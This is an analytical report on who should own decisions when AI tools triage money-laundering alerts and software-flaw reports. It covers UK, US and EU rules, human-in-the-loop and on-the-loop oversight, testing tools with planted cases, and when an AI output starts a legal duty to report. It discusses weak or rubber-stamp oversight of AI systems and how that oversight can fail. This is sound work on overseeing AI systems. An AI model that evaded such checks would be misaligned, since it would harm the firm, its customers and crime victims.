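An analyst who has four and a half minutes per alert cannot hire colleagues, move the alert threshold or rewrite the test. If review fails for one of those reasons, the cause is a decision that somebody else made. A firm that says "compliance owns this" or "the analyst has the final word" has usually merged five decisions:

- **Choosing the test:** which facts a finding must show, and what evidence the firm accepts for each.
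- **Setting the threshold:** which scores or severity levels get a person's attention, and how many missed cases the firm will tolerate.
- **Deciding a case:** whether to close, report, block or fix a particular item.
- **Accepting a risk left unfixed:** whether the firm can live with a known flaw, or a known gap in its monitoring, and for how long.
- **Checking that the arrangement works:** whether the other four decisions produce the results the firm expects.

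The owner of a decision has the power to make and change it, and answers for the result. An owner also has to act on evidence. Merrill Lynch's own analyses showed for years that some alerts below its threshold deserved investigation, but the people who controlled the threshold did not change it.

### What each candidate knows and stands to gain

Analysts have the best knowledge of individual files, and engineers of the flaws they have reproduced. Neither group sees the items that never reached it, so neither can tell from its own work whether the threshold for sending them items is right. If managers judge both groups by how many items they close, both have an incentive to close them quickly.

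The *accountable officer* is the named person who answers to the regulator, such as a money laundering reporting officer or a chief information security officer (CISO). The officer knows the law and sees the whole programme. But personal liability gives the officer a reason to report defensively, and the officer also has a reason to believe that the programme works. Bank of America's head of global financial crimes had a manager repeat a test that had exposed gaps, which is a good argument for having somebody else do the checking.

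Engineering managers and business owners know what a fix or a lost customer would cost, but they also bear that cost. The café's relationship manager was the right person to ask for the till reports, but someone whose bonus depends on the café's account should not decide whether to report the café.

A model's developers know where its training data is thin, and a vendor may also know how the tool performs at other firms. But both benefit if the tool looks successful. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) illustrates conflicts of interest with the conflicting incentives of a model's developers and its validators. Cybernews reports that Brian Moynihan of Bank of America made a similar point about AI models that find software flaws, saying the bank should bear in mind that the companies building them are also trying to sell it services.

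Internal auditors have no stake in the tool, but they know less about daily work. They also lose their independence if they help design what they later audit. The board controls the budget and can overrule everyone else, but it sees only summaries and has its own interest in keeping costs low.

The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge" of models, a useful standard that requires the person checking to have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Few candidates have all three. A model developer may lack independence, and a junior auditor may lack standing. A firm can combine these qualities, for instance by having an investigator from another team review the sample while the head of audit takes the results to the board.

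### Owners for suspicious activity

This division is a recommendation for a medium-sized bank, based on the incentives above. Some countries set parts of the division by law.

| Decision | Owner | Who supplies the evidence | Who should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Accountable officer, with the board's approval | Lawyers, on the meaning of suspicion; analysts, on what files contain | The vendor or model team, which may favour facts that the model reports easily |
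| Setting the threshold | Accountable officer | The model team, from samples of closed and below-threshold alerts | The operations manager, whose budget depends on the number of alerts |
| Deciding a case | An analyst for a closure; the accountable officer or a named delegate for a report | An investigator, from the original records | The relationship manager, who may lose a customer |
| Accepting a gap in monitoring | A senior executive or board committee, with an expiry date | Accountable officer, with an estimate of missed cases | The team that would have to close the gap |
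| Checking the arrangement | Internal audit or an outside tester | Random samples and planted cases | Anyone who made the other four decisions |

The fourth row covers problems such as a courier's deposit data arriving two days late. A committee might accept that delay for three months while engineers rebuild the feed, but it cannot accept the risk of not reporting a customer once somebody at the bank suspects a crime.

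### Owners for software flaws

| Decision | Owner | Who supplies the evidence | Who should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | CISO or head of product security | Engineers, on what they can reproduce; architects, on the threat model | The scanner's vendor |
| Setting severity levels and deadlines | CISO, after consulting the heads of engineering | Past incidents and the time that patches have taken | An engineering manager whose release dates would slip |
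| Deciding a case | The security engineer who tested the claim | The developers of the affected code | The developer who wrote the flawed code |
| Accepting an unfixed flaw | The business owner of the affected system, up to a set severity; a senior executive above it | The security engineer, on what an attacker could do | The team that would have to write the fix |
| Checking the arrangement | Internal audit or outside testers | Flaws that others later find in code the firm has scanned | The team that closed the reports |

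In the insurer's case, the finance director owns the nightly job that fetches spare-part prices. She knows what a week without prices would cost, while the CISO knows what an attacker could take from the finance server. If the supplier could offer only FTP, she would be the natural person to accept the risk. But the server also holds other people's payment details, and they would bear part of any loss without having agreed to the risk. Her authority to accept risk should therefore stop at a set severity.

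### Named officers in the UK and the US

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require most regulated firms to appoint a nominated officer, who must consider each colleague's disclosure alongside other relevant information the firm holds. Staff can prepare the file, but any criminal liability under section 331 of the Proceeds of Crime Act falls on the officer personally. These duties begin when a person makes a disclosure. If software closes an alert that nobody has read, the officer receives no disclosure, and these provisions do not settle who is responsible for the closure.

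The Senior Managers regime fills part of that gap. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other firms that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises since December 2019. The money laundering reporting officer, usually the same person as the nominated officer, needs regulatory approval, and the firm must give them enough authority, independence, resources and information. If the firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager runs, the regulator can act against a manager who did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. A manager who lets software close alerts therefore needs evidence of those steps, including the tests before launch, the monthly samples and what they did about the results.

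US rules place more of the responsibility on the institution. A national bank's board must approve its anti-money-laundering programme. The bank must arrange independent testing and name one or more people, usually called Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) officers, to coordinate and monitor daily compliance. The rules do not require BSA officers to decide every case.

Security law names individuals less often. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms requires the CISO and the highest-ranking executive to sign an annual compliance statement. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires management bodies to approve and oversee security measures at many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy and transport. Neither law requires those people to decide whether a particular reported flaw is real.

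### Where EU law requires human intervention

Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation addresses automated and AI decisions directly. It will apply to banks from 10 July 2027. It allows such decisions on three conditions:

1. The system uses only data that the firm obtained under the Regulation's rules on customer due diligence.
2. There is "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to take on, refuse or drop a customer, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, or to increase or reduce the checks on a customer.
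3. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report.

The second condition does not list closing an alert. On a plain reading, software could close one without human intervention, as long as none of the listed decisions follows from it. If closing the alert also moves the customer to a lower risk rating with lighter checks, a person has to take part. Regulators or courts may read the paragraph more strictly.

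The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, but mainly for uses on its high-risk list. That list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. No entry covers a private bank's monitoring for money laundering. The high-risk duties therefore probably do not apply to an ordinary fraud or laundering detector, although they could apply to a model that is also used for loan decisions. They could also apply to software that scores the analysts, because the list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

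Data-protection law can apply even where the AI Act does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In case C-634/21, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit-information agency. SCHUFA said it had only produced a score and the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender usually cannot explain a score that the agency calculated.

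If a vendor scores a bank's customers for laundering risk and bank staff close every account that scores above 0.9, the vendor's score might be the decision under the court's reasoning, even though an employee closes the account. The case concerned credit, so extending it to laundering is arguable but not settled law. Article 22 also permits automated decisions that another EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and Article 76(5) may come to provide that authorisation. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so the text could change. The UK has already replaced its version with more permissive rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but a decision with no meaningful human involvement still counts as automated.

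These EU rules mostly protect customers from action taken against them. When the software closes an alert about a customer, that customer has nothing to complain about. If the closure was wrong, the harm falls on the victims of the crime, who have no right to an explanation and will probably never hear of the alert. Their protection depends on the duty to report and on supervisors who check whether monitoring works.

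### What the US model guidance leaves out

For fifteen years, US supervisory guidance assigned some of these roles for statistical models. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for boards or their delegates to approve model policies and review them every year. Banks had to review each model at least annually. A separate statement in 2021 explained how these principles applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

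On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced both documents with SR 26-2, the revised guidance that contains the standard of effective challenge. It sets no fixed schedule for validation, and it recommends "clear roles and responsibilities with well-defined accountability" in place of specific duties for the board. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it, though they can still act against a breach of the law or an unsafe practice that results from poor model management. This is a considerable change of tone because, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law.

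A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes fixed rules that are not based on statistical or economic theory. It can therefore cover some parts of a monitoring system but not others. If a US bank copied OCBC's design, SR 26-2 would cover the statistical model that selects customers but not the language model that explains each selection to the analyst. It might also exclude a simple points system like the one in Bank of America's Event Processor.

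The same footnote still directs banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls excluded tools need. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that auditors will trace a model's output to any decision it affects, whichever guidance covers the model. That is sensible advice, but it leaves each bank to decide who validates the language model and who can switch it off.

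In April the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. They had probably not done so by mid-November. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's briefing of 16 November, describes the regulatory background in some detail but doesn't mention a request. The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

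### What supervisors now ask

On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that covers the AI systems SR 26-2 leaves out. It creates no new requirements for banks. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. Its main principle is that controls should tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

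National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Either way, the person needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to stop or change what the system does. The OCC warns against approval that amounts to clicking a button. Four analysts approving 8,516 closures a month would formally be in the loop, but they would lack the capacity to exercise that control.

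Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may use to place a system in one of four risk tiers: the consequences of its decisions, whether those decisions can be reversed, their impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its outputs, and where it came from. Actions that can look alike in a workflow may differ in reversibility. A bank can reopen a closed laundering alert next month and still report the activity, though late, but if software releases a hold on a suspected fraud, the money may be gone within minutes. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) includes systems that release fraud holds among the higher-consequence uses that may attract closer attention.

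Examiners had begun asking such questions before the framework appeared. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cites people familiar with the examinations, who said in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in customer checks and sanctions screening. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the questions included what limits banks place on AI agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can reconstruct their decisions, and how it would shut them down. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, but the published framework covers many of the same topics.

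The European Central Bank (ECB) has been more prescriptive, though about cyberattacks, not alerts. On 7 July, the chair of its Supervisory Board wrote to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises that AI models can now find flaws and write working attacks at unprecedented speed (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October. The plans had to assign roles, resources and dates, and cover faster patching, better monitoring, staff training and suppliers (Mondaq, *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats*, 2026). The letter makes each bank's management board mainly responsible, including for judging whether the work has enough staff and money. Banks may use AI tools for defence if they first assess the risks and keep people overseeing the tools.

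The Bank of England chose a softer approach. Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called the ECB's warning sensible but said his approach was "not about issuing edicts", as CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences as peers take lighter approach* reports.

### Must a person decide every case?

People who accept most of this division still disagree about the third decision. Some want a named person to decide every case. Others want a named person to own the rules and check a sample of cases, while software closes the cases that meet the rules.

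Those who want a person on every case can point to the law of suspicion, because nobody can become suspicious of a file that nobody opens. A person who signs a closure also has a reason to read the file. If one tired analyst overlooks a particular kind of laundering, a colleague may still spot it, but a single model may close every example, and criminals who discover this can keep using the same method.

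The usual objection is that a person can sign off a finding without judging it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, that current AI agents are hard to supervise, and that long use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. Firms place nearly all of the burden on users, telling them to double-check but giving them few means of doing so. This is a position paper based on earlier research, and it does not test compliance teams. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to take the needs of overseers as seriously as the capability of the agent, and they do not recommend leaving decisions to software.

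Supporters of software closure argue that the person who sets the rules can correct a fault in thousands of cases at once, whereas an analyst can correct only the case on the screen. They add that software applies the same rule consistently throughout the week and leaves analysts time to investigate the alerts most likely to be real. The firm can also learn how often the tool is wrong by fully reviewing a sample of cases, which it can't learn from thousands of hurried approvals.

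The objection is that such systems have failed before. At Community Federal Savings Bank, both the triage software and the internal audit that should have tested the programme were inadequate. Sampling also leaves most closed cases unread, so the firm knowingly gives up the chance to catch errors in them.

We can compare the two arrangements on equal time using the bank with a million transactions a month. Reviewing all 8,516 recommended closures at four and a half minutes each takes about 640 hours. If the analysts catch 54% of the tool's wrong closures, as Bono's analysts did with the mislabelled phishing email, they find about 11 of the 20 real cases. They would probably find fewer, because real cases are much rarer in the bank's queue than in Bono's.

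The same 640 hours would be enough for about 1,280 full reviews. If investigators chose the alerts at random and recognised every real case, they would find about three of the 20. Quick review of everything would catch more, even if the analysts noticed only one wrong closure in five.

The result changes if the bank knows where the tool tends to fail. In the earlier example, 15 of the 20 missed cases were among 1,516 international alerts. If investigators review 1,180 of those and 100 domestic alerts, they find about 12 cases. They also learn from the full reviews why the tool erred, so the owner can send every alert of that kind to a person next month.

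The principle therefore matters less than how many wrong recommendations hurried reviewers catch and how well the firm can predict where its tool fails. A firm can estimate the catch rate by planting errors and test its predictions on a random sample. Until it has done both, it has no good basis for claiming that either arrangement is safer.

### When each arrangement is defensible

A person should make any decision that goes against someone, such as a bank's decision to drop a customer, block a payment on suspicion or file a report. A person should also decide once any member of staff has voiced a suspicion. Human review is defensible only if reviewers have time to open the original records, can reject the tool's recommendation without being penalised, and catch an acceptable share of errors planted to test them. If these conditions can't be met, the firm needs to give each reviewer fewer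 alerts or limit the tool to a narrower task.

Software closure is easier to defend when the firm can reopen the case later, the category is narrow, and the firm has tested the tool on its own data. The owner should put the tool's authority in writing. For the invented bank, it might read:

1. The tool may close alerts about domestic payments. It may only make recommendations about international ones.
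2. It may not close an alert about a customer whom the bank is investigating, has reported, or has received a police inquiry about.
3. Each month, investigators fully review a random sample of closed alerts, and testers run 100 planted suspicious cases through a copy of the tool.
4. If the tool closes more than ten of the 100, it stops closing alerts that day. Only the accountable officer can restart it, in writing and with reasons.
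5. Internal audit tells the board every quarter whether the officer followed rule 4.

The limit of ten allows for chance. A tool that really misses 5% of suspicious cases would exceed it in about one month in 100, while a tool that misses 15% would exceed it in about nine months in ten. With a limit of five, the 5% tool would exceed it in more than a third of months, and managers would soon ignore the alarm. The fifth rule guards against what happened at Merrill Lynch by having someone other than the threshold's owner report inaction.

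Software teams can usually delegate more. A program can merge exact duplicates or close a report whose test case runs only against an imitation of the product, and anyone who disagrees can submit better evidence. But a named person should make any decision to leave a reproduced flaw unfixed, because the people at risk will not know that anyone made it.

### What a contract can move to a vendor

The regulator will hold the firm to its legal duties even if a vendor runs the model, collects the records, drafts the reasons and employs the first-level analysts. This is true even if a contract makes the vendor pay for some of the losses when its tool fails.

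From July 2027, Article 18 of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will bar firms from outsourcing the approval of their risk assessment, their internal policies or their criteria for detecting suspicious activity. Firms will also have to decide for themselves whom to accept as customers and what risk profile to give them. They will have to report suspicions themselves too, unless they outsource the reporting to another regulated company in the same group and country. They will remain fully liable for what their service providers do. Of the five decisions, a vendor may advise on the test and the threshold, but the firm has to approve them.

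Other rules have a similar effect but are less detailed. ECB-supervised banks stay fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology, according to Mondaq's account of the letter. Under SR 26-2, a US bank should understand a vendor's model, validate it and monitor its results, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the vendor may also acquire its own data-protection duties if clients rely heavily on its scores, but the bank keeps its duties too.

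A good contract gives the firm what it needs to do its part. National Law Review lists questions that the OCC's framework raises, including whether the bank can see what a provider's agents are doing, whether it will get advance notice of model changes, and whether it can test the agents and restrict or end their use. The last two are essential for a monthly test with planted cases, since an unannounced update can invalidate last month's result.

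Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) recommends that the contract specify, in testable terms, which data and systems the agent may use, which actions it may take and exactly when it must stop and ask a person. This is the law firm's own advice, not an OCC requirement. For example, a contract could state that the agent may close alerts on domestic payments below £2,000 if the customer has no open case, because "the agent handles low-risk alerts" is too vague to test. Mayer Brown also advises requiring the vendor to report any action outside those limits. The OCC suggests that examiners may treat such an action as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

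Suppose the vendor updates its model without notice and the tool wrongly closes 60 real cases before the bank finds out. The bank can recover up to £1 million in damages under the contract, but it must still reopen the cases, make any late reports and explain to its supervisor why it did not notice sooner. If the bank had no right to advance notice and no test of its own, the manager who approved the contract will have to give that explanation.

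## When an AI output starts a legal duty to report

The vendor's faulty update left the bank with 60 cases to report late. How late they are depends on when the duty to report began. Under reporting laws, the deadline usually runs from when a firm knows, suspects, detects or becomes aware of something, and those words describe people better than software. A monitoring tool can flag a customer and explain why weeks before anyone reads the alert.

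### If nobody has read the output, does the firm know?

The duty to report could begin when the system produces the output, when a person reviews it, or when a reasonably run firm would have reviewed it. To compare these readings, suppose a bank receives 10,000 candidate findings at once, and a careful investigator would report 400 of them. The bank has four analysts, who can each fully review 12 a day.

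If the duty begins at the output, the time limit is already running for 400 customers, and the bank cannot tell which ones. It would need about 40 analysts to finish reviewing all 10,000 customers within 30 days. Otherwise it would have to report them all, 9,600 of them without good reason. Under this reading, firms would also have an incentive to buy tools that flag less.

If the duty begins at human review, the 30-day reporting period doesn't start until an analyst makes a decision. The four analysts need about ten months to clear the backlog, so a report filed many months after the AI output could still be on time, even if the money left the country in the first week. A bank with no analysts would never miss a deadline, because no output would be reviewed.

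On the third reading, suppose a well-run bank would decide on each candidate within 15 working days. By then the analysts have covered 720, and about 371 real cases among the other 9,280 are overdue. This gives the bank a reason to hire, but it cannot be sure of its deadlines, because a regulator or court decides afterwards what was reasonable. What is reasonable also depends on what the output claims, and a possible terrorist payment, for example, needs attention the same day.

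### The 30-day limit in the US

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of the "initial detection" of facts that may justify one. If it has not identified a suspect by then, it may take up to 30 more days. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking agencies, restates both limits.

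The 30-day period for filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) starts at initial detection. According to the FFIEC manual, that is when an appropriate review has been done and the activity has been determined to be suspicious, not when an alert appears. Later FinCEN guidance, reprinted in BankersOnline's *Date of "Initial Detection" and the 30-Day SAR Clock*, repeats the point. Some outputs would not justify a report even after review. According to FinCEN's 2025 answers, deposits at or near $10,000 do not require one unless the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the reporting rules.

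This seems to support the second reading, but other parts of the guidance support the third. Under the manual, a bank should have enough staff, finish its review in a reasonable time and follow its own written procedures. Guidance reprinted by BankersOnline requires the review to start promptly once the bank has identified unusual activity that warrants investigation. The reporting clock can also start when the bank merely "has reason to suspect". The SEC's settlement with Merrill Lynch over alerts the firm never investigated also fits the third reading, although the firm had warning from its own tests and a settlement is not a court ruling.

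The reporting period may start before the compliance department learns of the activity. A banker asked the ABA Banking Journal (2017) whether it starts when anyone at the bank learns of the activity or only when the BSA officer does. The journal's answer quoted the manual, which refers to what "the organization" knows. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about reports of cash transactions, a federal appeals court accepted that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. The court was considering what people knew, so the case does not settle whether a bank also knows the contents of a file that no one has read.

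The guidance that distinguishes an alert from detection was written in 2006, when monitoring systems flagged transactions and people investigated them. It does not cover a tool that collects the records, tests an innocent explanation and recommends filing. A bank could still argue that no person had made a determination. That argument would be weaker if the bank also let the tool close alerts, because the bank would be treating the tool's output as its own decision when the tool closed an alert but not when it recommended filing.

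### The UK duty to report as soon as practicable

Under section 330 of the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act, a person must disclose "as soon as is practicable" after the relevant information "comes to him", with no fixed number of days. The Act does not specify whether information can come to a company through its software.

The second reading fits this wording best, because even the objective standard applies only to information that has reached a person. Under that reading, the duty can begin as soon as an analyst opens the file.

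A backlog of unread alerts may therefore leave nobody guilty of a late disclosure. But the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also require the bank to scrutinise transactions throughout its relationship with a customer, and a backlog of 10,000 would be strong evidence that it had not done so.

### The 24-hour and four-day limits for cyber incidents

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (16 November 2026) describes these three stages as in force.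 Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The Act does not define awareness in detail, as Hogan Lovells points out, but the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 does. Under that guidance, a manufacturer that receives a sign of trouble must assess it immediately, and becomes aware when that first assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" about the attack. The final guidance of 27 July keeps this test, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the test matches the Commission's approach to the EU's data-breach and network-security rules.

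Lawyers and practitioners differ on unread messages. Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, a legal commentary, argues that an unnoticed out-of-hours support ticket does not start the clock. It adds that if a ticket arrives during business hours on a Friday and nobody deals with it over the weekend, a notification on Monday may already be late. This view is close to the third reading, but the draft guidance contains no such examples. Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the vendor Copla, takes a stricter view in Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (2026). He says that if a customer tells an account manager about an attack, the company knows, even if its security team does not.

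Companies listed in the US have a separate duty to investors. The SEC (2023) requires a US company to disclose a cyber incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of determining that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* stresses that the company must assess materiality promptly, so it cannot extend the deadline by putting off the decision. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked in April for changes to the SEC's disclosure rules, but companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in late June, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide.

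A flaw that nobody has exploited usually triggers none of these deadlines, however severe it is. The EU rule applies only after an attack or a severe incident, and the SEC rule only after an incident. The separate duty to tell a component's maintainer about a flaw has no deadline measured in hours. The draft guidance makes exceptions to this duty for components that no longer have a maintainer and for open-source components that the manufacturer has copied and now maintains itself. China is stricter, and since September 2021 has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days of discovering them, exploited or not.

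### One bank alert under the three readings

Suppose a US bank's AI tool flags a furniture importer on Monday 2 March 2026. In February the company received $184,000 from 23 individuals and sent nearly all of it abroad within a day. The bank's procedures give an analyst 15 working days to decide on an alert, but the analyst doesn't open this one until 18 May. She decides on 19 May that the activity is suspicious, and the bank files its report on 10 June.

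| When the duty begins | Day 0 | Filing deadline | A report on 10 June is |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the output | 2 March | 1 April | 70 days late |
| When a reasonable firm would have decided | 23 March | 22 April | 49 days late |
| At human review and decision | 19 May | 18 June | 8 days early |

The manual's wording supports the last row. An examiner would still ask why the alert waited 11 weeks, and the delay would be hard to defend because the bank's own limit is 15 days.

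If the bank were in the UK, the analyst's duty under the second reading would begin on 18 May, when the information reached her. Telling the nominated officer the next day would probably be prompt enough. Under the other readings, the duty would have begun on 2 or 23 March, and the bank would need a good excuse for waiting until May.

### One software flaw under the three readings

A US manufacturer with shares listed in New York sells electronic door locks in Germany, so both the EU rule and the SEC rule apply to it. On 19 October 2026, its AI scanner reports that anyone on a building's network can skip the lock's login. Nobody reads the report. No cyber reporting deadline starts to run, even under the first interpretation, because the report describes a flaw, not an attack.

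At 22:10 on Thursday 5 November a customer emails to say that strangers are opening its doors, and attaches the logs. Two minutes later the manufacturer's AI support tool labels the message "probable active exploitation". The support desk opens at 9:00 on Friday, but nobody reads the message until 9:00 on Monday. An engineer then takes two and a half hours to match the logs to the flaw.

| When the duty begins | Manufacturer becomes aware | Early warning due | Full notification due |
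|---|---|---|---|
| At the output | Thursday 22:12 | Friday 22:12 | Sunday 22:12 |
| When a reasonable firm would have checked | Friday 11:30 | Saturday 11:30 | Monday 11:30 |
| At human review | Monday 11:30 | Tuesday 11:30 | Thursday 11:30 |

On the third reading, the early warning is two days late and the full notification is due the minute the engineer becomes certain. The Commission's demand for an immediate assessment makes that reading a serious risk here. The safest course is to send the early warning at once and add details later. If the manufacturer releases a fix on 13 November, the final report is due by 27 November on every reading.

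On 10 November the engineer discovers that the attackers have also copied the company's customer database. Management determines on Monday 16 November that the incident is material, so the notice to investors is due by Friday 20 November. The three readings matter less for this duty because, under the rule, the four days start when the company itself determines that the incident is material. An AI note on 10 November calling the incident "likely material" would probably not start them. But if management had all the facts by 12 November and waited until after the weekend to decide, the SEC could object to the delay.

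Bakas recommends writing one sentence in advance that defines "aware" for the company, and naming an on-call person and a backup who can start the reporting clock. He also suggests checking that whoever is on call this weekend has an account on the EU reporting platform and can log in from home. The manufacturer could add a rule that a "probable active exploitation" label triggers a page to that person at any hour.

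### What to record

The EU platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so the firm has to prove the time from its own log. A bank that wants to show when it made its determination has the same need. In the two examples, the records might read:

| Item | Bank alert | Door lock |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Full original text, 2 March, 02:14 | Email, logs and label, 5 November, 22:12 |
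| Model version | Monitoring tool 4.2, instructions of 12 January | Support tool 2.7, instructions of 1 October |
| Evidence checked | February ledger, customer file, six invoices | Customer's logs, test on firmware 3.1 |
| Decision | Report, 19 May, 15:40 | Exploitation reasonably certain, 9 November, 11:30 |
| Reason | No orders match the 23 payers, and invoice numbers repeat | Logs show the login bypass on three doors without the owner's permission |
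| Decider | Named analyst, then the officer who approved the report | Named engineer on call |

The firm should save the output itself, because a later run may give a different answer. Recording the model version lets the firm find every other decision that relied on a release later found to be faulty. Logging when someone first opened the file also helps, because under the third reading a regulator would examine the delay between the output and that opening.

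US banks must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. The FFIEC manual defines supporting documents as everything that helped the bank decide it had to file. On a plain reading, that includes an AI summary the analyst relied on, even if the final report does not quote it. Anything that would reveal the report's existence is confidential, so the bank needs to control who can see the tool's logs, including vendor staff.

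### FinCEN's answer on decisions not to file

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies said that a bank need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had encouraged such records but never required them. If a bank chooses to keep one, a short statement will usually be enough, though more complex investigations may justify more. Mondaq reports that Treasury under-secretary John Hurley had acknowledged banks' complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

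The FFIEC manual still says that banks should document these decisions, but a notice at the top of its page identifies the 2025 answers as more current guidance. The answers do not cancel obligations imposed on individual banks, such as the order requiring Bank of America to record the key facts behind each decision not to file. They also do not affect firms outside the US.

Lighter records save a lot of time. If analysts at the bank with a million monthly transactions spent two minutes writing up each of its 8,516 closures, they would spend about 284 hours a month. They could complete 568 full reviews in that time, which might do more to catch missed cases than the write-ups would.

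A bank may need to defend a decision to close an alert years later, after the analyst has left and the vendor has replaced the model. Under the manual, examiners should not criticise a bank for failing to file if it had an established process and followed it, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. To rely on that protection, the bank has to show that it followed the process. Examiners should also follow an alert through the entire process, and if software closed the alert, there is no analyst to ask.

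A good compromise is to have the system save everything except the reason, which the analyst gives in one sentence naming the record that settled the question. "Sister's estate confirmed by solicitor's letter" takes seconds to write and will still make sense years later. The analyst should write more when rejecting a recommendation to report, or when the bank has reported the customer before, because those closures are the most likely to be questioned. When software closes an alert, it should log the rule it applied and the records it used.

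### Does scanning create evidence against the firm?

Some lawyers and managers worry that a scan will leave the firm with thousands of written warnings it has no time to read. After an attack, a customer's lawyer could produce the door-lock report of 19 October and ask why nobody acted on it. That report would not exist if the manufacturer had never run the scan.

The concern has some legal basis. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the EU reporting duty depends on which flaws a manufacturer knows about, not on which flaws exist, and that the Act does not require manufacturers to search all their older products for flaws. The firm adds that manufacturers cannot control how they learn of a flaw. A complaint or a news article can start the reporting deadline, just as a scan can.

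Firms take a legal risk if they choose not to look for problems. Banks have a duty to monitor, so they cannot avoid the duty to report by switching monitoring off. From December 2027, manufacturers must test their products effectively and regularly throughout the support period, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged will not be enough. US courts can also treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it. Running the scan through the firm's lawyers may keep some of their advice private, but it does not make the flaw itself secret. Attackers can run similar models on the same software and may find the flaw before the firm does.

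The worry is a better reason to limit scanning to what the firm can review. Suppose the lock manufacturer's two engineers can check 40 candidates a week. They could scan the login and network code of the current firmware first, review those results, and then move on to older versions, with a dated plan explaining the order. If a customer reported an attack, they would search the unread candidates that day for any in the same component. The report of 19 October would then have been near the front of the queue, and the engineers might have fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it.
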